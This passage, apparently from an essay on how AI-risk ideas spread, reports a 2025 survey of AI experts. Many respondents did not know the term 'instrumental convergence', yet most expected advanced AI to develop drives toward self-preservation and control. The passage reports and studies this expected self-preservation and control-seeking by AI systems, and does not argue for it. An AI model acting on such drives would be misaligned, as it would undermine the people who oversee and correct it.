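Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Yet 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The sample is weak, since only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied. Still, some of the respondents who accepted Omohundro's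 conclusion must have known, at most, the name "instrumental convergence". They may have picked up the idea second-hand from the forums or reached it without them, which makes its influence hard to trace.
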